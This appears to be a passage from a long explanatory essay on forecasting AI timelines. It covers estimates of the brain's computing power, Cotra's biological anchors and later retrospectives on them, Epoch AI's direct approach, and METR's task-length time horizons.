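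The complications in estimating a neuron's computation arise largely in its dendrites, the branches that receive its inputs. Dendrites can combine signals in complicated ways and even produce their own spikes, whereas the simplest models represent them as wires. Carlsmith gives a toy calculation of how much computation this might add. A neuron with 1,000 inputs needs 1,000 additions and perhaps 10 FLOP to convert the sum into an output, or 1,010 FLOP. If ten branches each process 100 inputs in the same way before the neuron combines their results, the total is 1,120 FLOP, an increase of about 11%. Because the branches form a tree, there can't be more of these branch-level steps than inputs, which limits the increase to a factor of about 11.

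The limit applies to a model that processes all inputs at every step. A model that counts only spikes has a much lower starting total, so the computing power it needs could rise a hundredfold or more if it has to recalculate hundreds of branches every millisecond.

Simple models have done fairly well where researchers can check them. In one test on cells of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, a simple model's predictions had a correlation of 80% with the real response to a film, while the real responses to repeated showings had a correlation of only 85–90% with each other. But the retina is unusually easy to study, and there may be a reason nobody has had the same success deeper in the brain. Carlsmith considers the Hodgkin–Huxley equations more than detailed enough and settles on 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for firing, the same range as for the synapses.

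Learning could add to this, but nobody knows what method the brain uses to adjust its synapses. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted guessed that learning roughly doubles the computation, as they thought it does for an artificial network that learns by correcting its errors. (The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token implies that it triples the computation for such a network.) Some changes to synapses are also rare. Over two weeks, adult mice in one study lost and replaced only 3–5% of the small outgrowths that carry many of their synapses. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, which keeps the total in about the same range, but he calls this one of the largest uncertainties in the calculation.

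Brains also send signals other than spikes. Neurons release chemicals that spread to whole groups of cells, and some glia, the brain's supporting cells, seem to process information. These signals are mostly slower, rarer or less precisely aimed than spikes. For example, a neuron may have to fire several hundred times to release one packet of the larger signalling molecules. Carlsmith therefore expects these signals to add little computation, even where they matter a lot for behaviour.

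He finds the arguments for going below 10^13 to 10^17 stronger than the arguments for going above it. Neurons are noisy, and many seem to do overlapping work, so modelling each one may be wasteful. Evolution was also limited to slow cells that can grow and feed themselves, and it could never restart the design from scratch. Applying the same method to a computer chip, by counting the activity of its parts, could greatly overestimate how much arithmetic the chip does.

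### Scaling up from one part of the brain

The functional method avoids these details. It takes the computing power an existing program needs to do the job of one part of the brain, then scales that figure up by size to the whole brain. The roboticist Moravec (1998) did this with the retina in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*

He estimated that the retina detects edges and motion at a million points, ten times per second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so doing the retina's work would take

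10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which brings the total to 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, roughly comparable to 10^14 FLOP/s.

Moravec said this wouldn't be enough to simulate neurons. It allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, and a neuron can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. He had in mind efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

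As a check, he compared his figure for the brain with the computing power of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue had the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. The check is weak because he had no independent estimate of that efficiency.

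A bigger problem is that, besides detecting edges and motion, the retina anticipates movement, adapts to different light and signals when something expected is missing. Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), compares Moravec's figure with neural networks that predict the retina's output. Those networks suggest 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, and the top of that range equals Moravec's estimate for the whole brain.

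The multiplier is also uncertain, ranging from 10^3 to 10^6 depending on whether one compares the retina with the brain by mass, volume, energy use or number of cells. Scaling up Moravec's estimate for the retina therefore gives 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain, and scaling up the estimates based on neural networks gives 10^16 to 10^20. Carlsmith puts little weight on the higher range because the networks may be much larger than the task requires.

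Carlsmith applies the same method to the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, takes 10^9 FLOP per image. People recognise about ten images per second, so the program would need 10^10 FLOP/s to keep up. In his middle case, Carlsmith guesses that a program that recognised images as well as people do would need 100 times as much, or 10^12 FLOP/s, and that the task occupies 1% of the visual cortex. The visual cortex has 1–10% of the brain's neurons, so the task occupies 0.01–0.1% of the brain, and the estimate for the whole brain is 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s.

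More extreme guesses give results from 10^13 to 3×10^17. He calls the guesses "very made-up", so the close match with the synapse calculation is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Limits from energy and communication

Physics might set an upper limit on the brain's computing power. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, about 3×10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which is enough for at most 7×10^21 erasures per second. If each FLOP erased a single bit, an ideal computer with the brain's energy supply could do 7×10^21 FLOP/s. The limit falls to about 10^21 if each FLOP erases 8 bits, and to about 10^19 if it erases as many as the multiplying circuits of existing chips do.

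This limits what a conventional computer could do with 20 watts. It doesn't strictly limit how many FLOP/s a computer would need to match the brain, because the brain may not work through anything like FLOP. In theory, even very complicated calculations can require few erasures. Several experts told Carlsmith they were confident that matching the brain takes far fewer FLOP/s than the limit, mainly because cells use much more energy than the physical minimum. He agrees that a higher requirement is unlikely, but says the method doesn't conclusively rule it out.

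The communication method estimates the brain's computing power from how fast it moves information around. AI Impacts measures this speed in traversed edges per second, counting each spike through a synapse as one traversed edge, and estimates 1.8×10^13 to 6.4×10^14 for the brain. AI Impacts also found a fairly steady ratio of 500 to 600 FLOP per traversed edge across eight supercomputers. If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform about 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s.

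There is no strong reason to think the brain has the same ratio of computation to communication as a supercomputer. The supercomputer ratio reflects what engineers found worth building, and the brain has an enormous number of connections. Christiano instead compared the brain's communication with that of a single Nvidia V100 chip and found the chip about as good or better. That would suggest 10^14 FLOP/s or less for the brain, which is at least 100 times lower than the estimate based on supercomputers. Carlsmith has not checked either estimate.

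### The estimates side by side

The engineer Eric Drexler reached an estimate close to Carlsmith's. He compared several AI systems with the parts of the brain that do similar work and concluded in 2019 that 10^15 FLOP/s exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity.

| Estimate | What the computer has to match | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | the brain's overall behaviour, with efficient programs in place of groups of neurons | 10^14 |
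| Drexler | the brain's basic functional capacity | under 10^15 |
| Carlsmith | any cognitive task a brain can do, by whatever means | 10^15 probably enough |
| Kurzweil (1999) | all the brain's connections calculating at 200 times per second | 2×10^16 |
| AI Impacts | the brain's communication, converted at the ratio found in supercomputers | 10^16 to 3×10^17 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | the inner workings of a particular brain | 10^18, 10^22 or 10^25 |

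Kurzweil's figures depend heavily on what the computer has to reproduce. In 2005 he estimated that a simulation detailed enough to preserve someone's personality could need up to 10^19 calculations per second, but that matching the functions of the brain's regions would need only 10^14 to 10^15.

Estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain's abilities are more relevant here than estimates for emulating the brain, because an AI can plan without simulating brain cells. Estimates for matching its abilities cluster around 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s. Carlsmith warns that the experts he interviewed may not be representative and may lean towards low figures. He is also a philosopher, not a neuroscientist, and found no consensus among neuroscientists. His figure of 10^15 FLOP/s is a reasonable central guess, but it should carry at least two orders of magnitude of uncertainty in either direction.

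The 300 GHz machine, at 10^13 FLOP/s, is at the bottom of that range. Reaching 10^15 FLOP/s would take a hundred such machines, or about one H100 accelerator at its peak.

Memory could be harder to provide than speed. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, a total of 100 terabytes. A 2015 study of synapse sizes by Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated that a synapse can store at least 4.7 bits, which gives about 60 to 600 terabytes for 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Other studies suggest one bit or less per synapse. These amounts would be enough to store the strength of every synapse, and much of that information may be redundant, but a faithful simulation can't leave it out. Izhikevich would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the connections of his simulated brain. He didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every time step.

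## Estimates of training cost from biology

An estimate of the brain's speed indicates how powerful a computer must be to run a program as capable as a person, but not how much computation it takes to produce that program. That amount can be compared with the computation in a person's decades of learning, or in the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced the human brain. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, converted both into FLOP, added four more comparisons, and combined these six "biological anchors" into a forecast.

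Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that would speed up economic growth about tenfold, from roughly 3% to 30% a year. It is not quite the same as AGI, because an AI could in principle have that effect without matching people at everything.

The central values of the six anchors range from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 modern accelerators would take about 8 years to perform the lowest number of operations and 80 trillion years to perform the highest. The 10^30 FLOP that Karnofsky took from Cotra's framework is near the low end. All six values assume the algorithms of 2020, and Cotra expected the values to fall as algorithms improved.

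### From a brain's speed to a training cost

Three of the anchors assume that developers will train a neural network much like today's, only far larger. For these, the formula is

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × seconds per horizon × number of horizons

A subjective second is the amount of processing by a model that corresponds to one second for a person, however long the processing takes. A horizon is how long a model must act before it gets feedback on its performance.

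For the first term, Cotra multiplied Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain by ten, because human designs tend to be less efficient than nature's. Paul Christiano had briefly compared some technologies with their natural counterparts and found that they typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy. The factor of ten is therefore a judgement by analogy. It raises the estimate of training computation nearly a hundredfold, because a model ten times larger also needs more training data.

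The next step is to estimate the number of parameters. Existing networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run, and a model working at human speed would run between once every ten seconds and ten times per second. This gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. Cotra settled on about 30, which implies 3×10^14 parameters. That is slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain and 300 times as many parameters as Kimi K2.6.

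The number of horizons comes from a scaling law fitted to existing models:

number of horizons = 1,700 × parameters^0.8

For 3×10^14 parameters this is about 6.5×10^14, or roughly two horizons per parameter. With a horizon of 32 seconds, the whole calculation is

10^16 × 32 × 6.5×10^14 = 2×10^32 FLOP

The report's own median for short horizons is 10^31, 20 times lower. Cotra used a probability distribution for each input instead of a single value, which presumably explains the difference.

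The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token provides a rough check. At Hoffmann's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 3×10^14 parameters would train on 6×10^15 tokens and take about 10^31 FLOP, the same as the report's median. It would also need 15 times the effective stock of text that Villalobos and colleagues estimated, so developers would have to find other data.

Hoffmann's results also changed the scaling law. In a comment on nostalgebraist's link post *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jacob Hilton pointed out that the amount of data now appeared to grow in direct proportion to the number of parameters, rather than to that number raised to the power 0.8. Training a model 100,000 times larger than those of the time would therefore take ten times as much compute as Cotra had estimated.

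### How long a model waits for feedback

Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. She divided this range into three anchors with medians of 32 seconds, about 9 hours and about a year. Her median estimates of the training compute for these anchors are 10^31, 3×10^34 and 10^38 FLOP.

Her example of a short horizon is a model that answers customer service calls. It would first learn to write sensible English by predicting text, then imitate transcripts of real calls, then improve through customers' ratings. Each stage provides feedback within minutes, and most of the learning probably happens in the first stage, where feedback comes with every token. She thought models trained like this could automate more than 5% of paid work or make it much more efficient.

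The case for long horizons is based on how quickly people learn. A person can reach professional level at the computer game StarCraft in a few years, while DeepMind's AlphaStar needed 400,000 years of simulated play. Reading GPT-3's training text would take a person about 3,000 years. Cotra expected that a transformative AI would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, and that training would have to produce this ability. Evolution produced it in people by favouring animals that learned well over their lives. If training works in a similar way, a model may need months or years of experience before anyone can tell whether it learns better than a slightly different model.

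Human supervisors can shorten the wait for feedback by immediately rewarding behaviour that they expect to pay off later, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing its teeth. Developers can also break long reasoning into short steps and train a model on each. Some long-term skills may be so simple that a model needs few examples to learn them. OpenAI's program for the game Dota had a horizon of about two minutes, although a match takes about twenty, but it still beat people because its excellent combat skills made up for its mediocre strategy.

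Cotra tried a simple model of training that mixes several horizons. A fixed share of the data goes to the shortest horizon, the same share of what remains goes to the next horizon up, and so on up to 32 years. Lowering the share from 80% to 20% raises the average horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, and the computation needed for training rises in proportion, by a factor of about 150,000. Nobody knew which share was more realistic.

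Evidence since 2020 favours the shorter horizons, at least for work on a computer. Current language models learn mostly by predicting text, then by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can score. None of them needed years of experience between pieces of feedback, yet some completed the simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

### A lifetime, a genome and all of evolution

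The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A person takes about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, to become fully productive, so the calculation is

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Cotra then multiplied the result by 1,000, which brought the median to 10^27. She describes the factor as somewhat arbitrary, but she raised the estimate because existing models needed far more data than a person, babies may be born with useful knowledge that a model has to learn, and manufacturing costs in Christiano's comparison were 1,000 to 100,000 times higher than nature's.

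She also reasoned that if 10^23 FLOP, the amount used to train AlphaStar, were enough for transformative AI, some company would have built it already. She therefore ruled out requirements below that figure and reduced the probability of those up to 10^27 FLOP, which raised the median of the lifetime anchor to 10^28 FLOP.

The genome anchor uses the same formula as the neural network anchors but replaces the number of parameters with the 7.5×10^8 bytes in the human genome. Evolution searched among compact genomes that contain instructions for growing a brain, rather than adjusting each synapse separately, and perhaps developers could do something similar. With horizons of 1 to 32 years, the median estimate is 3×10^33 FLOP.

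Cotra doubted that anyone could quickly design such a compact network. It would have to do millions of operations per parameter per second, compared with 1,000 at most in her estimate for ordinary networks. She also tried the idea on a smaller problem, a model that learns new video games as quickly as a person. For an ordinary network with 3×10^9 parameters and a horizon of one hour, the calculation is

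3,600 × 10^11 × 1,700 × (3×10^9)^0.8 = 2×10^25 FLOP

At 2020 prices this would have cost about $200 million, so unsurprisingly nobody had done it. (The report gives the number of parameters as 10^11, but its result is correct only for 3×10^9.) With the genome's parameter count, it would have cost only two or three million dollars, and several groups had already tried and failed to train models to learn such skills. She took this as substantial evidence against the genome anchor.

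For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons, about 10^16 seconds, by the computation going on in all animals' brains at any moment. She assumed that the average ancestor was as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system she credits with 10,000 FLOP/s, and that 10^21 such animals were alive at a time:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

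Retellings often give other figures for this anchor. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, puts it at 10^45.

| Anchor | Central value in 2020 (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3×10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3×10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
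| More than any anchor predicts | none | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's personal probabilities, and she said that readers could reasonably choose others. She thought it defensible to put 25% on the last row but had trouble seeing how anyone could justify 50%. One of her reasons is that evolution used computation extremely inefficiently. AlphaStar's entire training took less computation than she estimates all animals together perform in one second, yet AlphaStar can do far more than the earliest animals with neurons.

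The figure of 10^41 is not an upper limit, though some readers have treated it as one. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's* objects that it counts only the computation inside the animals and leaves out the computation needed to simulate their environment. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, review other criticisms of the anchor and propose an alternative estimate based on thermodynamics.

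### From a requirement to a date

Three trends decide when a company can afford a training run of a given size, as Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains. Algorithms improve, computation gets cheaper and companies become willing to spend more. They fit together like this:

largest affordable run = spending × FLOP per dollar

requirement in a later year = requirement in 2020 ÷ improvement in algorithms since 2020

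The forecast date is when the first quantity reaches the second. One can also multiply all three trends together and treat the product as growth in effective compute, which is computation measured by what it would have been worth with the algorithms of 2020. If this growth is steady, then

years to wait = log(requirement ÷ largest run today) ÷ log(growth per year)

Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3×10^23 FLOP, and the medium-horizon anchor is 10^11 times higher. If effective compute grows by a factor of 3.6 each year, developers will reach the anchor around 2040, about 20 years after GPT-3.

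Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) summarises her full model's results as a roughly 15% probability by 2036 and a median of about 2050. The median is later than 2040 partly because she expected that spending and algorithmic improvement couldn't continue at the same pace indefinitely.

In 2023 Tom Davidson revised the model to include AI's own contribution to AI research. Systems that fall short of transformative AI can already do part of the work of improving algorithms and hardware. This brings better systems sooner, and those systems can do more of the work. According to Alexander, the revision moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

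### How the forecast has fared

John Crox compared the assumptions behind Davidson's model with measurements and projections from Epoch AI in 2025. Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, used the comparison in his February 2026 retrospective on Cotra's report. Cotra and Davidson had assumed that effective compute would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, while Epoch AI's figures imply a factor of 10.7.

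The computation used in the largest training runs accounts for a factor of 3.6 in the new figure, and better algorithms account for a factor of 3.0. The old total was coincidentally also 3.6, but it included a factor of only 1.3 for algorithms, which leaves about 2.8 for everything else. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computation, but ignored that companies would train their models for longer.

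These seemingly small differences compound every year. The next table shows the growth from 2020 to 2026 with the forecast's assumptions corrected one at a time.

| Assumptions | Growth per year | Growth over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 3.6 | 2,200 |
| Only computation corrected | 4.7 | 10,000 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 8.3 | 330,000 |
| Both corrected | 10.7 | 1.5 million |

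After six years, the forecast was therefore too low by a factor of about 700, and algorithms accounted for most of the gap. At the forecast's rate, that much growth would have taken eleven years.

The same two rates give very different dates for the anchors. This table starts from GPT-3 in 2020 and assumes growth never slows.

| Anchor | Reached at 3.6 times a year | Reached at 10.7 times a year |
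|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 2028 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 2033 | 2027 |
| Genome | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2040 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2046 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2051 | 2037 |

The later dates in the right-hand column are unrealistic as forecasts, because spending on a single training run would soon exceed the size of the economy. Still, an error in the growth rate can matter more than the choice of anchor. If training compute grows 10.7-fold a year, the largest runs reach the medium- and long-horizon anchors three years apart, although one anchor is more than 3,000 times the other. The column also gives evidence against the lifetime anchor, since by this estimate the largest runs passed its central value around 2024, and no AI has made the economy grow ten times as fast.

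### Why the algorithm figure was too low

In a passage that Alexander quotes, Cotra says that of her model's four main components, she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown on programs that classify images. They found that a 2019 program needed 44 times less computation to do as well as AlexNet, a famous program from 2012, which means the required computation halved about every 16 months.

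She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI. She argued that researchers can improve directly on a benchmark for image classification, but no one can measure progress towards a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* lists her assumption as a doubling of efficiency every 2 to 3.5 years.

This adjustment explains only part of the error. Without it, the estimated improvement in algorithms would have been about 1.7 times a year, still far below 3.0. The larger problem was the choice of task. According to Alexander, later research found that the measured rate can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Marius Hobbhahn, with two more years of data, assumed a doubling every 1.3 to 1.6 years, which was also too slow if the newer figures are right.

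*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that agree fairly well, with the required computation halving every 6 to 8 months. But *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* points out that the rate depends strongly on which older algorithm is used for comparison, so it is less certain than this agreement suggests.

Hobbhahn also criticised the model for using single values for the price of computation and the rate of algorithmic progress. If Cotra had given each a range of probabilities, as she did for the anchors, she would have been less certain that AI was decades away. Alexander says her forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026. The blogger nostalgebraist had made a similar complaint, that the model looked complicated but depended on one or two trends. He thought the falling price of hardware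 was the decisive trend and mentioned algorithms only in passing.

When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, it gave a date of 2030. Alexander takes this as a sign that the method was sound, because many forecasters now expect a similar date. But those forecasters rely on many of the same trends, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. The growth rates have now been partly checked against measurements, but the requirement of around 10^34 FLOP remains a guess until somebody builds such an AI.

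### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. In his view, the amount of computation that nature used is no guide to how much an unknown design will need, because the brain and a future AI may solve the same problems in such different ways that their computing requirements have no fixed relation. Earlier forecasters had made similar comparisons and been wrong. Moravec, for example, estimated the computation needed to run a brain-like program but ignored the computation needed to train it.

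According to Alexander's earlier article, *Biological Anchors*, Yudkowsky suggested when pressed that the right anchor for training lies somewhere between evolution and a human childhood. Evolution finds good designs by blind chance, while a child's brain is already good at learning from experience. Cotra estimates 10^24 FLOP for a childhood and 10^41 FLOP for evolution, a range far too wide to yield a date.

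He also expected new methods to change the computing power needed for training in ways that nobody could extrapolate. The model already includes improvements in algorithms, but the same article mocks the idea that a new method is just a large improvement of this kind. In its analogy, a Victorian scientist who wants to reach space by ship says that one could always stand a long enough ship on its end and climb it, so all that remains is to make ships more efficient. Describing a rocket as a very efficient ship would not have helped the scientist predict when someone would build one.

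Cotra's report doesn't require an AI to resemble a brain, however. She counts an anchor as correct if about that much computation is enough for any training run to succeed, whatever the method. The brain shows that general intelligence is physically possible with limited resources, but not how close developers' methods will come to nature's efficiency. Cotra assigned probabilities to the possible answers, while Yudkowsky thought that nobody knew enough for such probabilities to mean anything.

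### What the miss says about the method

In his retrospective, Alexander argues that events have mostly supported Cotra on this. Progress since 2020 has been fairly smooth and has come largely from more computation, and no new paradigm had replaced neural networks by early 2026. Cotra's forecast put AI too late mainly because one parameter was badly wrong, though smaller errors in the same direction contributed. Alexander gives Yudkowsky credit for a different argument, which was that AI would arrive sooner than Cotra expected because either neural networks would succeed early or people would find something better before the 2050s.

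Alexander also thinks the dispute over the anchors hardly affected the result. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and a model with only the medium-horizon anchor gives almost the same date. He considers the short-horizon anchor refuted, because existing systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are still not AGI.

That last step confuses two quantities. Cotra's horizon length is how long a model waits for feedback during training, while the research group METR, whose measurements Alexander refers to, measured the length of the tasks a trained model can do. A model that learned from feedback every few seconds may still complete a task that takes hours. Cotra gave this kind of generalisation as one reason short horizons might be enough, so the short-horizon anchor could still be right.

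Some of Alexander's readers replied that the details support Yudkowsky. One objected to the nematodes, which account for nearly all the computation in the evolution anchor. This critic argued that what happens inside an individual worm has no bearing on how people evolved, so a method that produces and keeps such a number is not grounded in reality, and nobody should trust its other numbers either. On this view, even if the errors in the highest and lowest estimates cancel out, the middle estimates are still unreliable because the same process produced them.

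This criticism of the evolution anchor is fair, but it is weaker as a criticism of the forecast, because the anchor has a weight of only 10% and the middle of the combined estimate stays in the medium-horizon range without it. The medium-horizon anchor also relies on guesses about model size, data and feedback, but researchers can compare those guesses with real training runs.

The critics' other example is the arrival of reasoning models around 2024. Companies trained these models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, so that extra computation while running a model could partly replace extra computation in training. Each earlier generation of OpenAI's GPT models had taken about 100 times as much training computation as the one before, but GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 with what was probably a much smaller increase. The critics say this is the kind of change Yudkowsky had predicted,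 because it broke the link between training computation and ability that Cotra's forecast depends on.

Alexander agrees that the change was real but thinks it was too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. In the comparison mentioned earlier, a model matched one trained with ten times the computation by using about 14 times as many tokens, which suggests a gain of around one order of magnitude. That is small compared with the distance from GPT-3 to the medium-horizon anchor, but not compared with the forecast's error after six years, which was slightly less than three orders of magnitude. Reasoning models may therefore explain a noticeable part of why AI seems further along than Cotra predicted, even though they don't overturn her framework.

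Epoch AI's *Direct approach* also criticises the model for its many adjustable variables and the very broad range of requirements that results. One forecaster recalls changing the inputs to his own best guesses soon after the report appeared and getting a median of about 2030. A critic asked what use the model was if it could just as easily give 2030 or 2050, depending on what the user already believed. He answered that working through the inputs had changed his beliefs. That seems a reasonable use of the model, but the date is only as good as the inputs, and two people who get different dates haven't learned anything until they find out which inputs differ.

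In 2022, two years after the report, Cotra moved her median estimate to about 2040. Most of the measurements that Crox used came later.

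## Estimates from models that already exist

Researchers can also make estimates without using biology, by measuring how existing models improve with more computation and extrapolating. A language model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows. Measuring this is easier than deciding how low the loss must be for general intelligence, because nothing on the curve marks that point.

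### From prediction error to a length of text

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed deciding this by asking how much of a model's writing an expert would have to read before recognising that no human wrote it. Epoch AI, where both worked, calls this method the direct approach.

The estimate starts from Hoffmann's formula for loss, in which E is the part of language that no model could predict. The rest of a model's loss, called its excess loss, measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of real text. With the constants that Epoch AI used, Chinchilla's excess loss is about 0.23 per token, measured in natural logarithms.

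Now imagine an ideal judge who knows both sets of probabilities. If a word is twice as likely in human writing as in the model's, seeing it doubles the odds that a human wrote the text. Averaged over many tokens, the evidence per token is roughly equal to the excess loss, so

tokens an ideal judge needs = 1.76 ÷ excess loss

The 1.76 is the average amount of evidence needed to get from even odds to 90% confidence. For Chinchilla, eight tokens would be enough.

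People are much worse at this, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the result by a slowdown factor. Epoch AI had no reliable data on the factor's size, so it polled its staff, whose answers gave a median of 53 and a plausible range of about 10 to 290. At the median, a human expert would need about 400 tokens, or 300 words, to recognise Chinchilla's writing.

The next step is to choose a length of text. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a model whose output experts can't tell from human writing must be at least as competent as the people it imitates. A model that could do this for a whole scientific paper could presumably do science, and cheap automated science would probably transform the economy. The average paper is about 5,600 tokens long, so a slowdown of 53 requires an excess loss of 1.76 × 53 ÷ 5,600, or 0.017, about a fourteenth of Chinchilla's.

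Finally, one solves the scaling law for the training run that reaches the target with the least compute. That run needs roughly 4×10^13 parameters and 4×10^16 tokens, or about 10^31 FLOP, the same as Cotra's short-horizon anchor. The token count is about a hundred times the effective stock of public text.

The problem is that the result depends heavily on the two guesses. With these constants, training compute grows with the 6.5th power of the ratio of text length to slowdown factor. Doubling the length multiplies the compute by 90, and increasing it tenfold multiplies the compute by 3 million.

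| Length of text the model must sustain | Slowdown factor | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,600 tokens | 290 | 10^26 |
| 2,000 tokens | 53 | 10^28 |
| 5,600 tokens | 53 | 10^31 |
| 5,600 tokens | 10 | 5×10^35 |
| 222,000 tokens | 53 | 2×10^41 |

The lengths of 2,000 and 222,000 tokens mark the 80% range from Epoch AI's poll. The table's estimates span a wider range than all six of Cotra's anchors together, so using measured curves instead of brains still leaves guesswork, but it is now in two numbers that researchers could measure. Barnett and Besiroglu suggested paying volunteers to read text one word at a time and say when they are 90% sure who wrote it. They also suggested testing the whole method on games such as chess, where the computation needed to match people is already known.

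### Why the direct approach gives something like a maximum

A model must be competent if experts can't tell it from a scientist, but it could do a scientist's work without seeming human. A Go program, for example, can beat every human player with moves no human would make. Imitating people perfectly is therefore probably harder than doing their work, and developers may find a method that needs less computing power.

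For this reason Epoch AI treats the result as a "soft" upper bound, and thinks it unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high if today's kind of model remains dominant. To turn the bound into a central estimate, its forecasting model takes the number of orders of magnitude between the bound and 10^25 FLOP and reduces it to five sevenths, so 10^35 FLOP becomes about 10^32. Combined with trends in spending, hardware and algorithms, this gave a median date of 2029 for transformative AI, with a 10% chance that it arrives by 2025 and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2084.

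The bound could also fail in the other direction. A paper leaves out most of the work behind it, and a model might learn to write convincing papers about experiments that never happened. An important discovery is also, by definition, unlike earlier papers. The forecaster Nuño Sempere, who reviewed the method, objected to the slowdown factor. He argued that judges who knew they were slow could correct for it, and that people probably misread evidence rather than just taking it in slowly. He also pointed out that a model might write almost perfectly but occasionally make a revealing mistake, like the image generators that drew inexact hands.

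In 2024 a team from Epoch AI reconstructed the data behind Hoffmann's scaling law from a published chart and found that the formula didn't fit. For a model of Chinchilla's size, it implied 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI scenarios, put the corrected constants into an older version of the forecasting model and got earlier dates. It also found that plausible changes to the text length and slowdown factor could move the median date decades later.

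Progress since then fits the idea of an upper bound fairly well. Llama 3.1's largest version took 64 times Chinchilla's training compute, but by the formula it should fool a judge for only twice as long, about 800 tokens. Models have improved faster than they would have if usefulness depended on that length. Agents now complete jobs that take experts many hours, largely because developers rewarded them for finishing tasks rather than for sounding human.

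### The length of task a model can complete

METR measures those jobs directly. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the human working time of tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled people to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes a type of average of their successful times. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%.

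Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. The chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

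Forecasters extend the trend with

future horizon = present horizon × 2^(time elapsed ÷ doubling time)

The doubling time depends on which models one includes. When METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its task suite in January, it estimated 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a common reading of the plot is a doubling time of four months. The next table shows how long it would take at each rate to get from 16 hours to 2,000 hours, about a working year. The last column assumes that effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, as in Crox's comparison.

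| Doubling time | Growth per year | Time to a 2,000-hour horizon | Growth in effective compute by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | 3.6 times | 3.7 years | 7,000 times |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 6.9 times | 2.5 years | 370 times |
| 4 months (press summary) | 8 times | 2.3 years | 250 times |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 17 times | 1.7 years | 60 times |

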